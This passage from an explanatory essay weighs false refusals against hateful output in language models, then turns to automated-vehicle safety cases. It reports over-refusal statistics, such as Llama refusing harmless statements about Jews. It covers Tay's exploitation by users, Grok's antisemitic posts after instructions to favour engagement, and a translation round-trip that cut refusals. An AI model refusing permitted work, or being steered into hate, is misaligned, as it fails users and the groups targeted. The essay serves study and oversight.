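κ = (0.835 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.67

Two human checkers reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement. Phi-4 is a good enough judge to show that refusals were common, but differences of two or three percentage points between models may come from its errors.

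Im and colleagues count every one of these refusals as false, which is too broad. Some comments, like the tenant's noise complaint, still make a point once the abuse is removed, but others consist only of hate, and a model may be right to refuse to rewrite those. Some of the refusals on HateXplain may therefore have been correct. A fairer test would separate the two kinds of comment.

The researchers also found that translating the texts into another language, rewriting them there and translating them back reduced GPT-4o mini's refusals on HateXplain from 11.78% to 1.09%. They suspect the model is worse at recognising abuse in that language, and they advise caution. A developer who used this method would also lose some protection against people who want to spread abusive text.

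### Two errors that vary separately

Al Hasan and Biswas tested the common assumption that a model which refuses a lot must at least be safe, using 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Besides ToxiGen, they used OR-Bench, a set of about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 655 harmful ones, on subjects from privacy to violence. They also used XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. One safe prompt is a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 replied that it could not help harm any living being, including a Python process.

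The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that five of the models refused and the percentage of harmful prompts to which they gave an unsafe reply:

| Model | OR-Bench: harmless refused | OR-Bench: unsafe replies | ToxiGen: harmless refused | ToxiGen: unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 | 50.04 | 4.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 | 17.08 | 0.05 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47 | 0.00 | 7.97 | 0.01 |
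| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 3.32 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

Across all the models, the two errors were practically uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused half of ToxiGen's harmless statements and still produced more hateful replies than any other model. Qwen 2.5 did well on both measures. DeepSeek R1 7B gave unsafe replies to nearly a third of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench but to only about one in 450 of the toxic statements in ToxiGen. A general safety score can therefore greatly overstate or understate a model's safety on hate speech.

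The false refusal rates are more reliable than the rates of unsafe replies. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models from different companies, whose estimates correlated at 0.99 for false refusals but only 0.36 for unsafe replies. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe replies on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, mostly because they disagreed about replies that began with a disclaimer and then partly complied. A person also reviewed 50 of the judges' disagreements, reportedly agreeing with one judge 47 times and the other 41 times. These counts can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50, so the review doesn't show which judge to trust.

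### Which groups models refuse to discuss

Im and colleagues compared each group's share of the refusals with its share of the original texts. The ratio averaged 1.63 for comments about nationality, so if they made up 10% of the texts, they would make up 16.3% of the refusals. Religion followed at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36. Comments about gender and sex had a ratio of 0.81, so models refused them less often than the texts overall. In most of the other languages tested, political ideology had the highest ratio or close to it, but in German race and ethnicity did.

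Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar imbalance in harmless text. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless statements overall, but 16.32% of those about Jews and 11.52% of those about Latinos. The related model Llama 3 8B rejected a statement by someone who was proud to be Jewish, responding that it could not provide anything discriminatory.

The same paper's figures don't support its conclusion that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Most of that finding seems to come from one model, Airavata, which gave hateful replies to 8.99% of the toxic statements about mental disability, a far higher rate than for any other group. Most of the other models show no such gap, and for DeepSeek R1 7B mental disability had the lowest rate of all 13 groups.

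Bias audits can miss unequal refusals because auditors often discard refusals before scoring the replies, as Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental illness. Two never refused. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what somebody should do in such situations, it refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

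Putting the refusals back in did not help. A polite refusal contains no biased words, so one dictionary-based tool rated the replies about North Koreans as less biased than before. Another tool registered a difference only because its list of hurtful words includes "can", which it found in "can't". The search for refusals also had to account for two kinds of apostrophe. Twenty replies used a curly apostrophe, and a program that looked only for straight ones would have put the second ratio at 1.15 instead of 1.76. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate for each group next to the bias score. This adds almost no work, because the auditors have already collected the replies.

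### Where to set the threshold

A model or filter can't identify hateful requests with certainty, so the developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the system refuses it. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1% of them hateful, and uses a filter that is 95% accurate on both hateful and harmless ones. Of the 10,000 hateful requests, it catches 9,500 and misses 500. Of the 990,000 harmless requests, it wrongly refuses 5%, or 49,500. About 84% of the requests it refuses are therefore harmless, despite its high accuracy.

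The developer can move the threshold. The other two rows in this table are also invented:

| Threshold | Hateful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Hateful requests missed (number) | Harmless requests refused (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 80% | 1% | 2,000 | 9,900 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 500 | 49,500 |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 100 | 99,000 |

Going from the permissive to the middle threshold stops 1,500 more hateful requests and adds 39,600 false refusals, or about 26 for each hateful request stopped. Going from the middle to the strict threshold adds about 124 false refusals for each hateful request stopped. The strict setting makes sense only if one hateful reply is more than 124 times as bad as one needless refusal. That may be true of a tutor for fourteen-year-olds, because a hateful reply might reach a child it insults, and a pupil who is refused can ask a teacher.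 It is unlikely to be true of a tool for professional moderators, who read abuse for their job and need software that will process it. Moderators also send far more hateful text than other users do, so the developer has to redo the calculation with figures from moderators' use.

The groups under attack bear most of the harm when the filter misses hateful text, particularly if the user publishes it. False refusals waste the time of historians, novelists and moderators, and they also harm the groups the filter is supposed to protect, as Llama's treatment of harmless statements about Jews shows. A developer therefore can't defend a very strict threshold just by saying it puts minorities first. Some members of those groups would rather put up with an occasional insult than have a chatbot treat their religion as a forbidden subject, and others would not, so the developer should ask them before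 choosing a threshold.

The two errors affect developers unequally. A hateful reply can bring the company bad press, whereas a user who gets a needless refusal usually rephrases the question or leaves. This gives companies a reason to be too strict about anything embarrassing, although competition for users gives them a reason to be less strict.

A second check can prevent many false refusals. The service could pass the 59,000 requests that the middle threshold flags to a slower, more expensive model instead of refusing them all. If that model is also 95% accurate and its mistakes are independent of the filter's, false refusals fall from 49,500 to 2,475, while missed hateful requests rise from 500 to 975. In practice the two would make some of the same mistakes because both learned from similar text, so the developer would have to measure the improvement. The service could also answer part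 of a doubtful request, as the tutor does if it offers a real propaganda speech with commentary instead of writing a new one.

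## Tay and Grok: hate speech after release

A developer chooses a threshold for the version of a service it has measured, but after release the developer edits the instructions, connects new sources of text and installs new code, while users look for weaknesses the testers missed. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted hate speech on Twitter after its release in 2016. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, did the same in 2025 on the same network, which had been renamed X.

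### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24, and expected it to improve by talking to people. Some users set out to exploit this. Many of the worst posts appeared because a user told Tay to repeat a sentence and it did, but Tay produced others without being told what to say. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for example, Tay replied that it was made up. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, by which time it had posted more than 96,000 times.

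Microsoft had reviewed Tay before the launch. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the Microsoft executive Peter Lee wrote that the developers had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the chatbot. Tay gave safe, prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, such as a man's death at the hands of New York police. Lee wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and he took full responsibility for it.

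According to Lee, Microsoft stress-tested Tay to make talking to it a positive experience. Testers with that aim would probably try the conversations that friendly users might have, whereas a red team would have tried to make Tay produce a slur. Microsoft also drew confidence from XiaoIce, a similar chatbot used by about 40 million people in China, but XiaoIce's good record came from different users on different networks. Motherboard, a technology site, complained that Microsoft seemed to have missed how much abuse there was on Twitter.

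A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft could have prevented this by separating the test version from the public account, without having to predict how users would behave.

### Grok, July 2025

Users of X can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post, and it replies in public. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes two earlier failures that began with changes to Grok's instructions. In February 2025, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It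 promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. The new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Late on July 7, xAI updated some of the code around the model.

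The antisemitic posts followed on July 8. A troll account with a Jewish-sounding name had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok responded that people with such surnames kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it told another user that he would round people up and put them in camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and deleted posts. On July 9 it released Grok 4, which it had planned before the incident.

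xAI published its explanation late on Friday, July 11. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had changed an "upstream code path", meaning code that runs before a request reaches the model. The update brought back deprecated instructions, which the developers no longer meant to use, and it was live for 16 hours. That puts the end at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, or 6 p.m. in New York, which fits Czopek's report that Grok began calling its earlier posts an error around then. According to NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

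xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by ablation, a method in which engineers remove part of a system, repeat the same requests and compare the results. It blamed three instructions:

- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in the reply
- to reply like a human and keep it engaging

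xAI said these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the conversation. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

### Doubts about xAI's account

Musk had given a simpler explanation on July 9, saying that Grok was too compliant and too easy to manipulate. But Engadget notes that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. xAI's later account can explain such replies if the conversation already contained extremist posts, but is much less able to explain them if the conversation was harmless.

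Other critics suspected the model itself. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably an early, unannounced release of Grok 4, as Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports. Ringer expected that a real fix would require retraining and that prompt changes would help only a little, but this was a guess, made before xAI published its explanation. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence in the instructions can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds, which supports xAI's explanation. He also pointed out that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, where conspiracy theories are common. Two weeks before the incident, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on, and received many falsehoods.

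The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and attributed the problem to Musk's wish to give Grok his own politics. The revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. The Decoder also complained that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training, so outsiders could not check how much of the problem came from the model itself.

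The ablations are good evidence that the three lines contributed, although nobody outside xAI can judge the results unless the company publishes them. The ablations don't establish that the cause was independent of the model. Instructions to be blunt and match the tone of a conversation don't mention Jews or Hitler, so that content must have come from the model's training or from the posts it was reading. An investigator could give the same lines and conversations to several companies' models. If the others stayed civil, Grok's training would be part of the cause. Grok's last place in the Anti-Defamation League's index is another reason to suspect its training, but only an indirect one.

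### What a test of the model alone can miss

A language model's output depends on all the text it receives. For Grok on X, the probability of a reply can be written as

P(reply | weights, system prompt, conversation, request)

where the vertical bar means "given". The conversation includes posts by strangers, and the service may add search results. A developer that tests the model with a standard prompt and one question at a time has measured this probability for one system prompt and an empty conversation. If the developer then changes the prompt, the result may no longer apply, even though the weights are the same.

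Suppose a chatbot gives a hateful reply once in 10,000 times in friendly conversations, but once in 20 times in hostile ones, because its instructions tell it to match the tone. If 2% of conversations are hostile, the overall rate is

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 in 10,000. A tester who used only friendly conversations would underestimate the rate by a factor of 11. These figures are invented, and they leave out a further effect. Each hateful reply becomes part of the conversation that the model reads before its next reply, so one bad reply makes another more likely. Users can also copy whatever provoked the first one and try it elsewhere within minutes.

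Tay is a cruder example of the same gap. Its developers could have tested whether it would repeat a slur on command, even though they could not have tested the posts that users would later write to teach it.

### Reviewing each change

A reviewer of the July update would first have needed to see the complete text sent to the model. The service can save this text, including the system prompt and the surrounding posts, before and after each update, and a program can then mark every difference. If xAI's account is right, the reviewer would have found the deprecated lines this way before any user did. Reading the published prompt might not have been enough, since code elsewhere can add instructions to it.

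Next, the developer would run a saved set of conversations through the old and new versions. For Grok, the set should have included threads full of extremist posts, attempts to make it praise Hitler, and harmless questions about people with Jewish surnames. The set need not be large. If the update made 2% of replies to hostile threads hateful, then by the rule of three, 150 independent replies would give a 95% chance of catching at least one hateful reply. The developer would also check that the new version had not started refusing ordinary questions about Jewish history.

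The developer could then release the update to 1% of conversations for a few hours and watch for complaints before extending it to everyone. It also needs a quick way to restore the previous version. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating at once, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., so the posts continued for roughly three hours or more. If a team restores the old version first, it can run the ablations without rushing.

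Companies change their software too often for an ethics panel to review every correction. Automatic tests can cover minor changes, while people review any change to the chatbot's tone, its sources or the subjects it may discuss. The number of words changed is a poor guide to whether people should review a change, because one sentence about tone may matter more than a page of formatting rules.

A review also has to cover every way a change can reach users. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that an employee got around xAI's review process in the spring. The company's promise in May concerned changes to the prompt. xAI said that in July an update to other code changed the instructions, which a rule protecting only the prompt file would not catch.

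### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, explains that Articles 34 and 35 oblige X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services. These risks are large-scale harms that a platform can cause, including the spread of illegal content. Hateful posts are illegal content where national law prohibits them, as section 130 of Germany's criminal code does in some cases.

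Platforms have to assess these risks every year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says it will examine whether X sent it a risk assessment report on Grok's functions before deploying them.

Legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concludes that X should have assessed Grok, because each of its three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system. X might argue that Grok is a separate product, but her conclusion is convincing for the Grok account, whose replies appear on X like anyone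 else's posts. The omission is easiest to excuse in the earliest report, because Grok came out only in November 2023.

Vergnolle calls this a scoping problem. If a platform can leave a service out of its report, it hardly matters how thorough the rest is. In one of its reports, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and judged its controls to be in order. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, including at least 23,000 of children. X could not have estimated that risk properly in an assessment that left out Grok.

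The Commission's case against Meta gives some idea of what it expects. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, the Commission objected that Meta had not properly assessed how severe and probable scam advertisements were, or examined tactics that scammers used repeatedly. By that standard, a report on Grok would have to estimate how often it posts illegal hate speech and how many people see it, and consider known tactics such as tagging Grok under a provocative post.

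Such a report would not have directly stopped the July update. If xAI's account is right, nobody there knew the update would bring back old instructions, so nobody would have warned the Commission. But an assessment made before Grok began replying on X could have identified altered instructions as a hazard, which X would then have had to reduce, for example by testing every update.

### The European and British investigations

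The Commission opened its investigation into Grok on January 26, 2026, after the sexualised images had spread. In September 2025, it had already sent X a request for information about Grok's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. Opening proceedings does not prejudge their outcome, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The case was still undecided in early December 2026. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. X is contesting a separate €120 million fine in court, with the US government's support. That fine concerned, among other things, the deceptive design of X's blue check marks, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

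Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service, and Ofcom is examining whether X did. On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had not issued a provisional finding by then and promised a further update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

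A decision on whether X had to assess Grok would also matter for hateful posts, although neither investigation began because of hate speech. Ofcom has dealt with hateful posts partly through separate commitments from X. In October, X met its targets for reviewing reports of suspect content faster, but Ofcom remained concerned about illegal hate and terrorist material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

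British law also leaves a large gap. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if people can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. The Act may therefore not cover a hateful reply in a private chat that it would cover as a public post on X, even if the reply insults a child who is reading it.

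### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Tay's hate speech was foreseeable in March 2016. Twitter was known to have abusive users, and Microsoft knew that Tay learned from the people who talked to it. The developers had prepared answers on sensitive subjects, which shows that they expected some trouble. Lee was right that nobody can predict every misuse, but before release Microsoft could have invited a few hundred people to try to make Tay say terrible things in private, and learned from the results.

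The case against xAI is stronger because it had more warnings. Nine years earlier, Tay had shown what users of the same network might do with a chatbot that copied them. Grok's failures in February and May had shown that a change to its instructions could reach the public without proper review. xAI could have foreseen that some future update would alter the instructions by mistake. It could also have foreseen that a chatbot told to match the tone of posts on X would sometimes match the tone of extremist posts, even though it probably could not have predicted which old lines would return or that Grok would call itself "MechaHitler".

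If the critics are right that Grok's training contributed, the harm was at least as foreseeable. xAI knew it had trained Grok partly on posts from X, and it could have tested the model for antisemitism in hostile conversations before any of the July changes.

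## When an automated vehicle is safe enough to release

A developer can test a chatbot on hostile conversations in private, where the worst replies hurt nobody. Testing a vehicle is harder because the most important failures involve people in the road. Developers of automated vehicles therefore look for most hazards through written analysis and simulation before they test on public streets.

### From hazard to test

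In a hazard analysis, engineers list the vehicle's functions, such as braking or pulling over, and ask what would happen if each one failed, came too late or started at the wrong moment. They then rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether anybody could still prevent the harm. The car industry's usual standard for this work is ISO 26262. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports Koopman and Wagner's 2017 argument that this standard suits the predictable parts of conventional cars but not decisions made by neural networks. A network can misjudge a scene even when no component has failed. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.

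A scenario catalogue turns the hazards into tests. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars. Testing five vehicle speeds, four running speeds, ten distances, three kinds of light and three road surfaces gives 1,800 versions of the scenario (5 × 4 × 10 × 3 × 3). A simulator can run them all overnight. On a closed track, a team can repeat a few dozen with a dummy, mainly to check that the simulator modelled the brakes and sensors correctly. Road tests come afterwards, with a person ready to take over. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving advised giving relevant scenarios to a neutral body, which could build common acceptance tests from them. Every manufacturer's vehicles would then be tested on near misses that only one manufacturer had recorded.

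Developers also replay real crashes in simulation. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat human mistakes such as speeding, but it provides no evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because old crash records don't contain any.

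### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a driverless shuttle that passes a primary school, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What a critic should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects children in time | 400 track runs with dummies | Did any dummy start behind a parked bus? |
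| It drives slowly enough to stop | Speed logs and braking tests | Were the brakes wet? |
| It stops safely if a sensor fails | Simulated failures | What if two sensors fail in the same storm? |

The format makes a missing test easier to notice, but nobody can question a hazard that the engineers never listed.

The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The company divides possible hazards along several dimensions, sets criteria for accepting each part and checks the evidence before releasing a new version. Waymo itself decides which risks are reasonable, so outsiders need a standard for judging that decision.

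### Safer than which driver?

The best-known standard is a positive balance of risks, meaning automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving. The German commission considered this a condition for licensing any automated system. It added that if the balance is positive, risks that engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road.

The result of the comparison depends on which human drivers the automated vehicle is compared with. Suppose drunk, tired or distracted people drive 10% of all miles and cause 40% of the deaths. The other drivers then cause 60% of the deaths on 90% of the miles, so their death rate per mile is two-thirds of the average. An automated vehicle with a death rate 20% below the average is safer than the average human driver, but a sober, attentive driver who switches to it raises the risk per mile by a fifth (0.80 / 0.67 = 1.2).

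These invented figures also bear on a complaint by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) blames slow acceptance of automated vehicles partly on drivers' illusions about their own ability, since nearly all of them claim to be better than average. Many drivers do overrate themselves, but if a minority causes much of the harm, most drivers are safer than the average and may reasonably ask for a vehicle safer than they are.

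A vehicle's safety also depends on where it drives. One that has driven safely on wide, dry streets in Phoenix may cope badly with snow, and a comparison based on Phoenix would not show this. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...*, grants that automated vehicles are unproven on London's streets but doubts they will have much trouble there, because central San Francisco is also crowded and complicated.

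Finally, a fall in total deaths can hide a rise among one group of road users. If automated vehicles cut a region's yearly deaths in cars from 60 to 30 but raised pedestrian deaths from 40 to 50, total deaths would still fall by 20%. Chen and colleagues cite 2019 research that found differences in how well software detects pedestrians of different races, so harm could also shift between groups of pedestrians. A reviewer should ask how deaths and injuries would change for each kind of road user before adding them up.

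### The argument for early release

About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If automated vehicles could prevent a tenth of such deaths, waiting for perfect ones would result in thousands of avoidable deaths a year. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that releasing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

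The RAND model begins with a vehicle that is known to be somewhat safer, but before release this is exactly what reviewers don't know. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that a vehicle would cut deaths by 20%, and a 30% chance that it would raise them by 40%. The expected change is

0.7 × (−20%) + 0.3 × (+40%) = −2%

which hardly justifies putting a million of them on the road. A fleet of fifty is a different matter. It can do little damage if the pessimists are right, and its record will help to settle the question. The case for early release is therefore strongest for a small fleet that the developer enlarges as evidence comes in.

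Automated vehicles can also fail in ways that human drivers don't, for example when many of them wait for the same remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Slotkin reports, Waymo's vehicles treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer, and several vehicles stopped and blocked the same junctions. Nobody was hurt, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night, but in an earthquake the blocked streets might have held up ambulances.

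### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The approximate counts below follow from its published differences:

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
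|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 crashes | 3 crashes | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small number, so luck may have played a part. But the 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to about 8.8, which would still be 85% below the figure for human drivers.

Injury crashes involving pedestrians were also 93% lower, those involving cyclists 86% lower and those involving motorcyclists 82% lower. The data therefore show no sign of the shift of harm from car occupants to pedestrians in the invented example. The mix of crashes did change, however. Collisions between vehicles at junctions fell from an expected 404 injury crashes to 15, while front-to-rear collisions fell only from 169 to 88 and make up nearly half of Waymo's total. The front-to-rear figure includes both crashes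 in which a Waymo hit the car ahead and those in which another driver ran into a Waymo.

Waymo compares its vehicles with passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its vehicles drive most, and raises the human injury crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate drops from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower.

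Other limits are harder to remove. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, and Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers alone because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To account for the age of the cars, an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, nearly the same as the 92% reduction against all cars. The published comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day and includes hardly any driving in snow. It also pools years of software versions, so it can't show whether a recent update made the vehicles less safe.

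Waymo did the analysis itself, which calls for some caution. But it must report these crashes to the federal government, it publishes the data for others to recalculate, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so an outsider could have caught a gross exaggeration. The results are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has been much safer than the average driver on the city streets it serves. They don't apply to other companies' vehicles, which have different sensors and software.

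### Whether the miles suffice for deaths

Deaths are so rare that even this distance is barely enough. NHTSA (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would need

3 / (1.10 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

to rule out a death rate above that average. Other estimates move the target. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which requires 303 million miles. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, arrives at 1.12 for the first half of the year in NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, which requires 268 million. Waymo's 271.3 million miles lie between these figures.

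Driving 273 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet's death rate was no worse than average. To show that its rate was at most half the average, the fleet would have to drive about 545 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 431 million miles, instead of 273 million, to show that it was no worse than average.

Reviewers also have to decide which deaths count. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The Waymo was involved in his death but apparently didn't cause it. In London that June, a Waymo hit a motorcyclist while an employee was driving it, the company told O'Malley after many people had blamed the software. If reviewers count every death involving an automated vehicle, they have to count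 human drivers' involvement the same way. The national rate doesn't do this, because it counts each death once even if two or three vehicles were involved. It also includes country roads and motorways.

Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths in the areas it serves, and reports them together with serious injuries. A new company has driven almost none. Chen and colleagues recount that Kalra and Paddock of RAND showed in 2016 that proving safety by road testing alone could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles. The evidence before release therefore has to come mainly from scenarios and the safety case, and crashes after release show how good that evidence was.

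### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate manufacturers, published its report in 2019. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour. With firm braking, it could have stopped in about 25 metres.

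The software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the car's path. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. When it identified the danger, a built-in delay postponed braking by one second. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless emergency stops, much as a developer relaxes a filter to prevent false refusals. Uber also disabled the car's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

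The person behind the wheel was supposed to be the last safeguard but was watching a programme on a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and criticised Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test vehicles from two people to one.

The harm was foreseeable. People cross roads outside crosswalks every day, and psychologists had known for decades that people who monitor a reliable machine stop paying attention. The fault would probably have shown up in simulation if the test scenarios had included one pedestrian with a bicycle on an unlit road.

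### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an automated vehicle operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The vehicle braked but hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which clearing the lane would have been reasonable.

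Few reviewers would have predicted the whole sequence, but an engineer who asked what would happen if the car pulled over with someone under it would have found the hazard. The German commission wanted vehicles to enter a "safe condition" by themselves in an emergency, and called for a common definition of that condition. Cruise's engineers evidently took it to mean being out of traffic, but with a woman under the car, the safe condition was to stay still.

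Road testing would have been a poor way to find the fault. Cruise estimated that without a correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the lowest rate, a tester would need to drive 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Cruise corrected the software in all 950 vehicles, but California had already suspended the company's permits, partly because it had not properly told officials about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

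### Santa Monica, 2026

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road in front of the Waymo. It was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but couldn't stop in time. She reported minor injuries.

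Waymo said that its vehicle had slowed to under 6 miles an hour before it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That is a real advantage, but the comparison assumes that both drivers were travelling at the same speed when the child appeared. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice opening its investigation, NHTSA raises the question of whether the vehicle was already cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, with children, double-parked cars and a crossing guard nearby. A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly needs about 7.4 metres to stop from 17 miles an hour, and about 3.5 metres from 10.

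The vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, so the information it needed was available. A child running out between cars there is among the most foreseeable traffic hazards. It is less certain that Waymo's review failed. Its engineers had probably considered such a child and accepted a speed of 17 miles an hour. If so, the dispute is about how much risk they should be allowed to impose on the child.

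### Correcting mistakes after release

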